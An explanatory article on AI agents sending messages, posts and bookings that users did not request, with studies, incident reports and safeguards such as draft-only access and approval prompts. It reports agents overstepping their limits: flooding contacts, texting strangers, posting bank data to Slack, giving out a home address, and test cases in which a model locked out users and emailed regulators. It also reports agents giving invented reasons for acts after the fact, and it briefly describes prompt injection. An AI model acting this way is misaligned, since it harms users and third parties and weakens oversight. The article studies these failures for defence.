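# Unrequested messages, posts and bookings sent from users' accounts by AI agents

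## What counts as an unrequested message, post or booking

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser. While a chatbot answers a question about restaurants with text, an agent can look up the restaurants, compare opening hours, reserve a table and write to the guests, all from one typed sentence. To do this it needs connectors, the links through which a user gives it access to accounts such as Gmail, Outlook, Slack, a booking site or a social network. Connectors let the agent take outbound actions, which are acts that reach someone other than the user, such as a message, a call, a public post, a reply or a booking. The person or business reached is the recipient.

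When an agent sends a message, the user usually wanted it sent. An outbound action is unrequested when the user did not ask for it and the task did not need it. Unrequested outbound actions are one kind of overreach, which is any action by an agent that goes beyond its task. Deleting a file that nobody mentioned is also overreach, but it is not an outbound action because nothing is sent to anyone.

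Suppose a user types "find a table for four on Friday". The agent has access to the user's email, calendar and social media account, and to a restaurant-booking site. The user has said nothing else. The things it might do next sort out roughly like this:

| Possible action | Status | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Search for restaurants that seat four | Requested | Nobody |
| Check which of them have a table on Friday | Necessary | Nobody, or the restaurant if the only way is to ring |
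| Book one of the tables | Unrequested | The restaurant, and whoever else wanted that table |
| Email the three guests the time and place | Unrequested | The guests |
| Post the plan on social media | Unrequested | Anyone who follows the user |
| Reply to an old email thread about having dinner some time | Unrequested | Everyone on the thread |

An act can fall within a user's request even if the user did not name it. For example, when an agent is looking for a restaurant table, phoning a restaurant with no website is an outbound action, but the search can't go on without it. Booking the table may also affect people the agent never contacts, such as another party that loses the table. They are third parties, a term that covers anyone affected who is neither the user nor the agent's maker, including people whom a message only mentions.

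### From a typed sentence to a delivered email

A user has to connect an account before an agent can send messages, post or make bookings from it. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes typical steps: the user picks the app in the settings, signs in, reviews the permissions and completes the authorisation with the provider, such as Google. The user may do this months before the agent sends, posts or books something unrequested.

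OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the loop that follows the typed sentence. The model receives the conversation and a list of available tools, with a short description of each. It then generates text, which it can address to a tool instead of the user. If it does, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again. This continues until the model marks its turn as finished.

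For the dinner, the model's first call might search the booking site for Friday and return three restaurants. A second call checks 7:30 and finds that one of them has room. The model can then answer the user and stop, or it can generate another call, this time to the mail tool, with three addresses, a subject line and an invitation. This call has the same form as the search. Unless a setting stops it, the application passes it on, Gmail accepts it because the user authorised the app, and three friends receive an email from the user's own address.

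Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools, tools are "model-controlled" by design: the model can find and call them based on the context and the user's prompt. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the form of that control to whoever builds the application. The model also has limited information about the tools. Yan (2026) points out that no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description fully describe its effects (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

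An agent can act while the user is away from the keyboard. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. If an action requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, and otherwise the task runs without pausing for review.

### Access to the account and authority for the act

The permissions a user grants to an app are broad because they describe kinds of action. Google lists one for Gmail as "Send email on your behalf". It has no field for a purpose, a recipient or an end date. The list also has no permission for writing drafts alone, since those that cover drafts also cover sending.

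Microsoft's mail works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists permissions to send from the user's own mailbox and from shared ones, so an agent may be able to write in the name of a whole team. An organisation's administrator can leave permissions out when preparing the request, but Microsoft's final screen has no tick-box for each one, and clicking "Accept" grants every permission requested.

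ChatGPT has its own permission settings in addition to the provider's. Users can have it ask every time, let it read without asking, or let it take low-risk actions without asking, and for some accounts they can allow everything. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may require additional review. These settings control only when ChatGPT asks before using access it already has, so a user who wants to remove that access has to disconnect the account.

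None of this establishes what "find a table" authorises. A neighbour who has a key to water the plants can also open the wardrobe, but the key does not give them permission to. Similarly, an agent with permission to send mail has a general power, and each request authorises only part of it.

OpenAI draws this line in its own rules, which require an agent and its user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects (such as sending emails) are acceptable, and when it must stop to ask. The agent must keep to the agreed scope even when going further seems to be in the user's best interest, though it may ask to widen that scope. One example is close to the dinner case. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the assistant may suggest ways to approach that person, but "in no circumstances" should it message the peer on its own. This wording dates from October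 2025. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 revision concern other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers and false premises. OpenAI also acknowledged in the 2025 text that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules, so the rules are evidence of what the company wants from its agents but not of how they behave.

### Authorised, or merely welcome

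Users seldom list what is off limits, so much of a request's authority is implicit. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, build this into a formal definition. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action $op$ is "overeager" when

$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

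Under this definition, an action counts if it is outside the authorised set and either changes the environment $\Sigma$ or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones, $R_{\text{sensitive}}$. The definition comes from work on coding agents and files, but it applies fairly well to email. An email to the guests changes the contents of three inboxes. An invitation left in the drafts folder could also count because it changes the user's mailbox, although it would not be an outbound action.

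All the difficulty is in $A$. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of harmless tasks that were identical except that one version stated the limits of the user's consent. The agent never overstepped when the limits were stated, but did so 17.1% of the time when they were not. The tasks involved files and shell commands, so the same rate should not be assumed for email, but a request like "find a table for four on Friday" also leaves its limits unstated.

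Whether booking is in $A$ depends on what the user meant by "find us a table", which in some households means "get us one". If the user had typed "sort out dinner on Friday", a booking would have been well within the request. A list of three restaurants with free tables would have met the request as typed, yet many users would be delighted to learn that the table was theirs. Such cases are hard to classify because the user did not authorise the act but would probably have agreed to it.

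Yan separates two tests that get mixed up here. Task authorisation depends on whether the assigned task required the act, and preference on whether this user wanted the assistant to do it alone, ask first or never do it. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, such as sending an RSVP to a dinner host, and seven went beyond them. One of the seven was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 98 of the 109 participants who saw a prompt for it approved. Another was a public post that the user was going travelling, which only 35 of 109 approved. The call and the post have the same status on the authorisation test, but participants' preferences about them differed widely.

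The tests can also conflict when an action is part of the task. In Yan's scenario, the task included booking a ride to the airport, but a participant might still want the assistant to ask before spending $35.

Preference is hard to determine before the act, even if an agent that guesses it correctly seems to have done nothing wrong. In one arm of Yan's experiment, participants saw 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Yan's data don't show whether they reconsidered or clicked without much thought, and a careless approval has no real consequences in a simulation. Authorisation is easier to check, because someone can compare the act with the user's words and their setting before anything goes out.

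Definitions differ on whether a user's approval brings an act within scope. Yan compares the airport call with the original task, so it still counts as overreach after the participant approves it. Under OpenAI's rules, explicit approval widens the scope, so the same call would be within bounds. Both descriptions seem fair, because the call was the agent's idea and the user then agreed to it.

Authorisation also can't mean that the user must spell out everything. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while taking care over effects in the real world. Choosing 7:30 over 8:00 for the search fills in a detail, but writing to the guests is a new act that involves new people.

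### Five forms, and two neighbours

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents and coded 261 of them as "boundary violations", in which an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The category is much wider than outbound actions (it takes in an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot), and a count of reported incidents can't show how often such things happen. For messages, posts and bookings a finer division helps, because the remedies differ. In terms of the dinner:

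1. The agent adds a message. The user wanted a restaurant, and the guests get an invitation.
2. The agent sends a requested message to the wrong person or place. The user says "tell Maria we're on for 7:30", and the note goes to a different Maria, or to a channel that the whole office reads.
3. The message discloses too much. The user does ask for an invitation, and the agent explains in it that Thursday was impossible because of a clinic appointment it found in the calendar.
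4. The agent repeats itself. One invitation was wanted and the guests receive four. The plumbing can contribute to this. According to TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter article, an application now resumes a paused tool call by sending the original call again, and the US National Security Agency has noted that the Model Context Protocol does not itself enforce that a repeated call has no second effect.
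5. The agent books when the user only wanted information. Wang and colleagues have a close relative of this in their collection, a journalist who asked an agent to find cheap eggs and ended up owning a dozen.

Prompt injection and overreach can produce similar emails for different reasons. Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent, such as hidden instructions on a restaurant's web page for any visiting agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. In overreach, nobody plants anything, and the agent takes an extra step on its own while working on an ordinary request. Qu and colleagues keep the two apart, as does Yan. OpenAI's list of risks puts misunderstanding a task and being misled by a third party under one heading, which makes sense for a company that wants the agent to pause in both cases. But a filter that removes planted instructions would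 not stop an invitation like the one the guests received, because nobody planted instructions to send it.

A requested message that contains a mistake does not count as unrequested. If a user asks the agent to send an invitation and the invitation says 8:30 instead of 7:30, the agent still had the authority to send it. A message sent to the wrong Maria is also a mistake, but it counts as unrequested because the user never authorised any contact with her.

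Whose account the agent used matters too. In some well-known incidents, agents posted from their own accounts. The question of authority is much the same in those cases, but the recipient does not see the user's name on the message.

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about who should decide whether an action goes ahead. In the dinner example, the decision comes after the model has generated a call to the mail tool with the three addresses in it, but before anything has left the account. The user could do the sending themselves (draft-only) or answer an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. They could also set a standing rule for a whole kind of action. A model could check each action and either let it run or refer it to the user (automated review). Or the agent could use its own judgement. According to OpenAI, too much freedom leads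 to bad surprises, and too many confirmations lead users to approve without reading.

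## How ordinary requests end in messages nobody asked for

Whether or not the user requested a message, the model generates a tool call and the application passes it on. Users can usually tell what was sent and who received it, but they are mostly guessing about why the model generated the call. Most public cases rely on one user's posts or an interview with one user, and few include logs of what the agent received and generated. The causes below are therefore interpretations of the reported facts, and some are better supported than others.

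### Messages that repeat

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began trying out an open-source agent called OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd said the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

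Neither Boyd nor Bloomberg's reporters identified a technical cause. A model that misjudges a request once usually sends one stray message, so 500 messages suggest that something kept restarting the agent. A timer could have done this, and Boyd already had one running for the digest. Incoming messages could also have done it, if each one started a run and each run sent a reply. A text that the agent sent to Boyd might then have come back as a new incoming message and started another run, and so might a reply from his wife asking it to stop. The application might also have failed to register that a message had been sent, and sent it again. All of these explanations fit what Boyd described, as does an ordinary bug.

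The cause matters because some checks would miss a loop. Checking each message separately could let all 500 through, whereas an hourly limit would have stopped the messages early without assessing their content.

Loops of this kind are older than language models. The incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed include one in which an Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 2018.

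OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied to Bloomberg about the software in general. In the full article, published by The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, he called the tool unfinished and said it was meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. He blamed the main security breaches on users who had not read the guidelines. Boyd thought the software had been released far too early, and he rewrote parts of the code himself to make it safer. Steinberger disagreed, saying that an open-source project is public from its first day and so can't be released too early.

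Much of the expert comment in the same article concerned a different danger, data theft. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer judged OpenClaw by the "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb under which an agent is especially risky if it has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world and reads untrusted content. An attacker needs the untrusted content to reach the agent, the private data to steal and the outside communication to get the data out. Boyd reported no attacker, and an agent needs only the ability to communicate to flood someone's contacts by accident.

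### Talk that becomes an instruction

In January 2026 a smartphone user in South Korea, whom the press identified only as A, was talking with Gemini, Google's AI model, about an imaginary scenario that involved entering China illegally. According to A's account in Asia Business Daily's *I Never Sent That*, Gemini wrote a "declaration of illegal entry" and texted it in the early hours of the morning to an acquaintance A did not know very well.

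A said that Gemini announced it would send the declaration and asked for confirmation. Taken aback, A asked why it would send such a thing, and the text went out immediately. Google responded that the user may have selected "Yes" on the confirmation screen.

Both versions include a request for confirmation, but they differ on how A answered it. Either A typed a startled question, which the software misread as consent, or A tapped "Yes" by mistake and the confirmation step worked as designed. A log of the exchange would settle this, but Google's wording ("may have") suggests that it had not checked A's log. Google's explanation also doesn't account for why Gemini offered to text an acquaintance during an imaginary conversation.

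One plausible explanation is that a model has to work out from the text alone which sentences are instructions. A person helping a friend with a short story would not post the villain's letter, because they know it isn't real. People write declarations to send them to somebody, so sending the declaration was the natural next step in the story. Gemini can send real texts on Android phones, and the application can't distinguish a call that belongs to the story from one the user wants.

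After A's story spread, other Android users described similar experiences. One said that Gemini tried to call the National Human Rights Commission in the middle of a conversation. Another said that they asked for advice about a crush and Gemini tried to message that person. Both reports are unverified. Both users said that Gemini "tried", which would fit a confirmation step that usually works.

Voice assistants were sending unrequested messages years earlier. Wang and colleagues include the case of a couple in Portland whose Amazon Alexa recorded their private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. According to the repository where the researchers found the case, Alexa mistook the conversation for a command. The couple found out only because the employee told them.

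### Initiative without a check

In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that an AI personal assistant had sent an email from her account without checking with her first. She was an early user of the assistant, Instinct, which was still open only to selected users. The email was innocuous. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site TechCrunch, she said sending it without asking broke her trust, and she disconnected Instinct from her email.

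This is the mildest of the cases and in some ways the most informative, because neither the email's contents nor its recipient seems to have been a problem. Stanton objected that Instinct had not asked her before sending it. The summary does not record what she had asked Instinct to do, so the email may have served a task she had set. If so, it was within the task but against her preference, as the airport ride in Yan's experiment could be. If not, it was entirely unrequested.

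Either way, the cause is easier to identify than in Boyd's case. Instinct had permission to send, and nothing required it to stop first. Spear Street Technology, which operates Instinct, said it took such security concerns seriously and had changed the product to rule out certain actions, which suggests that the earlier settings had allowed them.

An assistant may keep a user's emails after the user disconnects the account. In the same month, the AI Incident Database recorded a second complaint about Instinct, from the founder of an AI product, who said they had cut off the assistant's access to Google and it had then summarised emails it still held. Such an assistant could still repeat what it had read, although it could no longer send messages from the mailbox.

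In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) mentions a man who said that Muse, Meta's agent, gave his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his home. People who trade second-hand goods often have to exchange addresses, so an agent handling a sale could treat the address as one more detail to fill in. Most sellers would want to decide for themselves who gets their address and when.

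### A private report in a company channel

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, a team of agents from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In early October 2026 he wrote on X that an agent had posted his personal bank balances and a detailed breakdown of his expenses in his company's Slack, under his name. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, describes the screenshots Mac published. The post, a "monthly financial audit", covered card payments and the septic drains for a home gym Mac was building in a barn. It went to the channel for the company's executives. When Mac complained, the agent replied that the error was its own and that it would delete the post if it was still up.

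A monthly audit sounds like a job Mac had ordered, so the report was probably requested, but the agent sent it to the wrong place.

Press reports gave two different causes for the leak. Ancell's *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (2026) linked it to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, blamed a mix-up between chat names. Both explanations could be true, and the way the product works suggests how.

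SpaceXAI markets Grok Bot as a small staff of agents. According to the company's announcement, quoted at length in Tsai's *Grok Bot* (2026), SpaceXAI's own employees often run several bots at once, with one acting as a "chief of staff" over specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting and other work. SpaceXAI presents it as an advantage that the user is no longer "the middleman". *What Is Grok Bot?* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the agents share one persistent cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal.

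Suppose a user has one bot that handles expenses and another that posts updates in Slack. If the two have separate access and the expenses bot picks the wrong name from a list of chats, it gets an error because it can't post in Slack. If they share a computer on which Slack is already open, the same mistake sends a bank statement to the executive team. Sharing a computer lets each bot's mistakes affect more accounts, and with no person relaying the information, nobody notices that it is going to the wrong chat. It is unconfirmed whether this is exactly what happened to Mac.

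It is also unclear why an approval step did not prevent this post. Digital Matters describes Grok Bot's agents as stopping for approval before they send, publish, pay or delete, but that description dates from 21 October, about two weeks after Mac's posts. SpaceXAI may have added or tightened the step in between. The step may also have existed all along without covering this post, or Mac may have approved the post without reading it.

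The agent's apology does not help to choose between these. Landymore describes an investor, Matt Smith, whose agent ordered him 72 eggs. When Smith demanded a reason, the agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs on his shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent said it had added the eggs for no reason. An agent's explanation is also generated text, which can be correct but tends to fit whatever the user has just said, so a confession made seconds after an accusation is weak evidence about the cause.

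Content can also be misdirected without a team of agents. Wang and colleagues cite Meta's stand-alone AI app, which routed personal conversations, including audio recordings and medical questions, into a public feed called "Discover". Users were not fully aware that they were publishing them. InternetUA also mentions mistaken table reservations and muddled guest lists for children's parties, which it attributes to agents confusing details, context or similar names. It gives no specifics, so these examples are at best a sign that bookings go wrong in the same way as messages.

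### The model's own view of what is right

Nobody suggested that the agents in the cases so far were acting on principle, but Anthropic described something closer to that in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's report on how a model behaved in tests, published alongside the model. Anthropic had put the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, given it access to a command line, and told it in its standing instructions to do something like "take initiative". Under those conditions, the model frequently took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement with evidence of the wrongdoing. In one published example, the model was working for a fictional drug company, found what looked like plans to falsify a clinical trial, and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration.

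These were test cases, so no real regulator received a tip. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done similar things but that Claude Opus 4 did them more readily. It accepted that whistleblowing might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

The warning about incomplete information seems to be the most important point. A folder that appears to document fraud could belong to an auditor, a novelist or a training course. An employee who finds such a folder can ask around for a week before calling anyone, while an agent may have only the files in front of it. In Stanton's case, asking the user would have solved the problem. But if the model has concluded that the user is the wrongdoer, asking that user for permission defeats the purpose of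 the report, so the model has a reason to skip the check that would catch a mistake.

Whether such an email is unrequested depends on whose request counts. The person who wrote "take initiative" had loosened the limits on the task, and that phrase could be read as allowing a report to the authorities. The users in the scenario had not asked for one.

In later testing, described in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found rare instances in which the model sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. These emails did not involve a moral judgement, so they are more relevant to the dinner invitation than the whistleblowing tests are. Outside testing, an agent built on OpenClaw had been told only to contribute code, but it published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution.

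A Reddit user said that ChatGPT had reported somebody to the FBI, without being asked, by sending an email from a connected Gmail account. On 20 September 2026 Katie Miller shared screenshots of the Reddit discussion on X, and her post drew more than 8.2 million views. In the screenshots, ChatGPT appears to state that it searched the connected account and sent an email. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026), the screenshots were unverified and no independent evidence confirmed that the email was sent.

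The allegation is possible, since ChatGPT can send email from a Gmail account if the user has connected it and the settings allow it. But the evidence is largely ChatGPT's own statement that it sent the email, and a model can produce such a statement when it has sent nothing, just as Smith's agent cited a line on a shopping list that did not exist. The promise of "no more" unauthorised actions in the headline also comes from the chatbot and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. The account's "Sent" folder or OpenAI's record of the tool calls would be better evidence. The tests of Claude Opus 4 don't show what happened here, because they concern another company's model under instructions that an ordinary Gmail user would never write. Until somebody produces a record of the email, the case remains an allegation, and it is too early to explain why ChatGPT would have sent it.

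### What incident collections can count

Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They read the source reports for each one and dropped 255, for instance because no deployed agent was involved or nothing had gone wrong.

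From what remained they developed 12 failure modes, and an incident could fall under several. They also coded each incident by autonomy. In a low-autonomy incident the user took part in every step, while in a high-autonomy incident the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. This is how the incidents fell out, in the order in which a user would meet the problems:

| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
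|---|---|---|
| Users don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Users can't tell where information comes from | 224 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| Users can't easily pause or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
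| The error is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| Those affected can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over time | 56 | 13 |
| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| Users come to depend on the agent | 54 | 5 |

The 261 boundary violations are the largest group and the one closest to this subject. They were no more concentrated at high autonomy than the collection as a whole, with a share of 35% in both. By contrast, 54 of the 60 errors that became visible too late were at high autonomy. This fits the way messages work, because a user can ignore what a chatbot says when it oversteps in conversation, but an agent that oversteps with a mail tool has often finished by the time the user looks. The 42 cases without effective repair include a gym member who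 lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's agent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends heavily on its configuration, specifically how much it does between check-ins with the user and whether one comes before the step that matters. By their reasoning, the journalist who asked for cheap eggs would have received a list if the agent had only been able to report.

The cases above partly support Wang and colleagues. Boyd's flood of messages began after he added iMessage, and Stanton's assistant could not have written to anyone without permission to send. But a model that kept track of what was imaginary might never have offered to text A's acquaintance, whatever the settings, and a model that read the names of chats correctly might have kept Mac's finances out of Slack. Wang and colleagues also relied on news reports, which seldom record whether an approval step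 existed, rather than on an experiment. They recommend that future researchers test the claim by varying the configuration while keeping the model and the task fixed.

Wang and colleagues stress that their counts reflect publicity. Public collections favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and they miss incidents that companies caught internally or nobody noticed. Stanton's harmless email is in a database because a well-known investor complained about it and a reporter covered the complaint. The same email sent by the same assistant for a dentist in Leeds would probably have left no public trace. Publicity doesn't depend on strong evidence either, since the unverified FBI story reached millions of people.

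The collection also misses some of what was published. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 were relevant. At that rate, the whole remainder would add roughly 230 records, making the collection about a third larger. The repositories overlap very little. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title in either repository, only six appeared in both. The snapshot dates from June 2026, so it excludes the later Instinct, Mac and FBI stories.

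None of these figures shows how often agents send unrequested messages, posts or bookings in everyday use. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many agents sent in total from users' accounts over some period, and how many of those went beyond the request. Providers can get the total from their logs. The second number is harder to get because somebody would have to compare each act with what the user had typed. Complaints are a poor substitute because some users, like the couple in Portland, learn of a message only from the person who received it. Experiments like the one by Qu and colleagues do produce rates, but only for set tasks in a test environment.

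## The case for letting agents only draft, or send only with approval

Stanton disconnected her assistant from her email after it wrote to someone without asking. Some engineers would have given it less access from the start. They favour draft-only access, in which the agent writes messages but only the user can send them. A milder version lets the agent send each message once the user has approved it.

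### Taking away the means to send

In *Agentic Email*, the software engineer Martin Fowler (2026) describes a draft-only setup that someone told him about. The agent runs in a closed environment with access to email but not the internet. It writes suggested replies to a text file, which the mailbox owner reads before deciding what to send. The file is plain text because a formatted message can hide instructions from a human reader.

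Fowler is worried about attackers. He points out that many services reset forgotten passwords by email, so somebody who can steer the agent might take over the user's other accounts. Cutting off outside communication removes one part of the "lethal trifecta", the rule of thumb that Schulz applied to OpenClaw. Fowler makes no argument about overreach, but the setup should work against it too, because an invitation that nobody requested stays in the text file with the other drafts, regardless of why the model wrote it.

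Email programs use separate protocols for reading mail (IMAP) and sending it (SMTP), so a user can let an agent read mail without letting it send any. *AI Agent for Email Triage*, a page from the agent software project ConspiracyOS, describes an agent with IMAP access and no SMTP credentials, on a system that also blocks the network port for outgoing mail. The user can add a second agent to send approved drafts, which can't read the inbox. The agent that has read about Thursday's clinic appointment then can't email the dinner guests about it unless the user approves a draft that mentions it.

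*Assistant*, an email program published on GitHub, follows a more general rule that the agent may act alone only when the user can undo the action. The agent may draft an email alone because the user can delete the draft, but sending one requires a human because a sent email "can not be unsent". It is less clear that a booking is irreversible, since the user can often cancel it.

Google's permissions for drafts in Gmail also cover sending, so the application has to enforce a draft-only limit. It can do this by giving the model a tool for creating drafts and no tool for sending. Fowler's text file avoids the problem because the draft doesn't enter Gmail until the user puts it there.

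### Asking before each message

The milder restriction lets an agent send messages, but only after the user approves. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer asked ChatGPT to send an email, clicked "Details" to read exactly what it would send, and then clicked "Allow". The email arrived seconds later. Gemini told the same reviewer that it couldn't send email directly and could only help with a draft.

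In ChatGPT, the approval card describes the app and the proposed action. The user can decline the action, allow it once, or allow future low-risk actions from the same account. Another button, "Always allow", stops the repeated approval requests altogether, but OpenAI doesn't offer it to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review. Emails may need such review, so some users may never see the button on a card for an email. OpenAI warns that the setting to allow all actions carries elevated risk. In some cases ChatGPT refuses a sensitive action without showing a card.

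OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers bookings made through the web browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer. The suitable tasks it lists include checking restaurant availability, and finding an appointment at a motor vehicle office and preparing the booking for the user's approval. So in the dinner example, ChatGPT should search freely but stop before it books the table. Even if a user lets ChatGPT visit every website, which OpenAI advises against, ChatGPT should still ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

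OpenAI has promised a similar approval step since its first agents. In 2025, its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* said ChatGPT would request permission before "actions of consequence". That product, since discontinued, also had a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites, according to OpenAI's old help page, *ChatGPT agent*. The cloud browser that took over its work depends less on the user watching. It can continue after the user has closed the computer, and it pauses when it needs an answer.

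Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 in *Introducing dots*, look for useful work before the user has asked for any, but OpenAI limits what they can do with what they find. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that a dot's background research uses read-only tools. At launch, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) described the general rule as approval before sensitive actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. In another, from December's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot notices that a recently bought television has become cheaper and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

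Meta's rules for Muse are similar. Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but it can do "low-risk" tasks without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* adds that users can connect an email account without letting Muse send from it, so they can limit it to drafts. Muse also keeps a record of what it has done and what it plans to do. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) that resembles the dinner, the agent suggests a party menu that takes friends' dietary restrictions into account, then sends the invitations. If it sends them by email, it should ask the user first under Meta's rule.

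Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says only that some tasks in the live browser "may require" confirmation. It also advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

Other companies avoid judging which messages are risky. Under the rule in Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, must ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Protocol, which makes software for coaches, has users approve actions one at a time. It deliberately left out an "approve everything" switch, according to its *AI agent/Approvals & safety*. Egbon (2026), in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox*, similarly advises users to accept Claude's help with the inbox but not let it send without their approval.

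The companies largely agree about email, and the uncertainty is mostly about the "low-risk" category. That category may include the case of the man whose address Muse gave to strangers. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, identifies him as Matt Robb and describes the screenshots he posted on Threads. Muse had negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price and arranged a pickup, and Robb said he learned of the visit only afterwards, from Muse. A chat message to a buyer is neither an email nor a purchase, so it may not have been one of the acts that Muse always asks about.

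David Singleton, who works on AI at Meta, said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He said the company had looked into similar reports earlier and had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood points out that neither those findings nor the screenshots establish what happened to Robb. If Robb did approve the pickup, he apparently didn't realise what he was approving, and a request for approval should make clear to a seller that a stranger will be on the way.

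### A rule in the software and a rule in the prompt

After the buyer's visit, Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. Unlike an approval setting, his instruction becomes part of the text that the model receives, together with the buyer's messages, the developer's instructions and the goal of selling the item. It makes the model less likely to generate a tool call that arranges a pickup, but it doesn't block the call if the model generates one anyway.

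A software limit acts at that later point. The table compares four ways to stop an agent from sending email, assuming that the model generates a call to send and no other safeguard is in place.

| Limit | What happens to the call |
|---|---|
| The agent has no sending credentials | The mail server refuses it |
| The application has no send tool | The application has nothing to run |
| The application requires approval | The call waits for the user's answer |
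| A written instruction tells the model not to send | The email goes out |

Agenta, which makes software for running agents, describes a system for approving agents' actions in its documentation. Before an action runs, the software allows it, asks the user, or blocks it. Each tool can have its own rule, and a tool without one follows the agent's default. A new agent can initially read without approval, but the software asks the user before the agent writes or sends anything.

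The difference matters most for agents that run for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a written rule reduces the chance of an unrequested message to one in a thousand for each email the agent handles. At 50 emails a day, the agent handles 1,500 in a month. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one unrequested message in that month is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1500} \approx 0.78.$$

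An agent with no means of sending cannot send an unrequested message, however many emails arrive. Applications also often shorten a long history before running the model again, which can remove an instruction given weeks earlier.

Written limits are still useful. In tests by Qu and colleagues, stating the limits was enough to keep Claude Code within them. A written rule can also be much more specific than a setting. Few applications have a switch for "Answer questions about the bicycle, but don't give anyone my address", but a user can easily type it. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* recommends preliminary instructions for new users and distinguishes finding a better internet deal from signing up with the provider. People who want firm limits would use such rules in addition to the software's own limits, because a model that misreads the task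 may also misread the rule.

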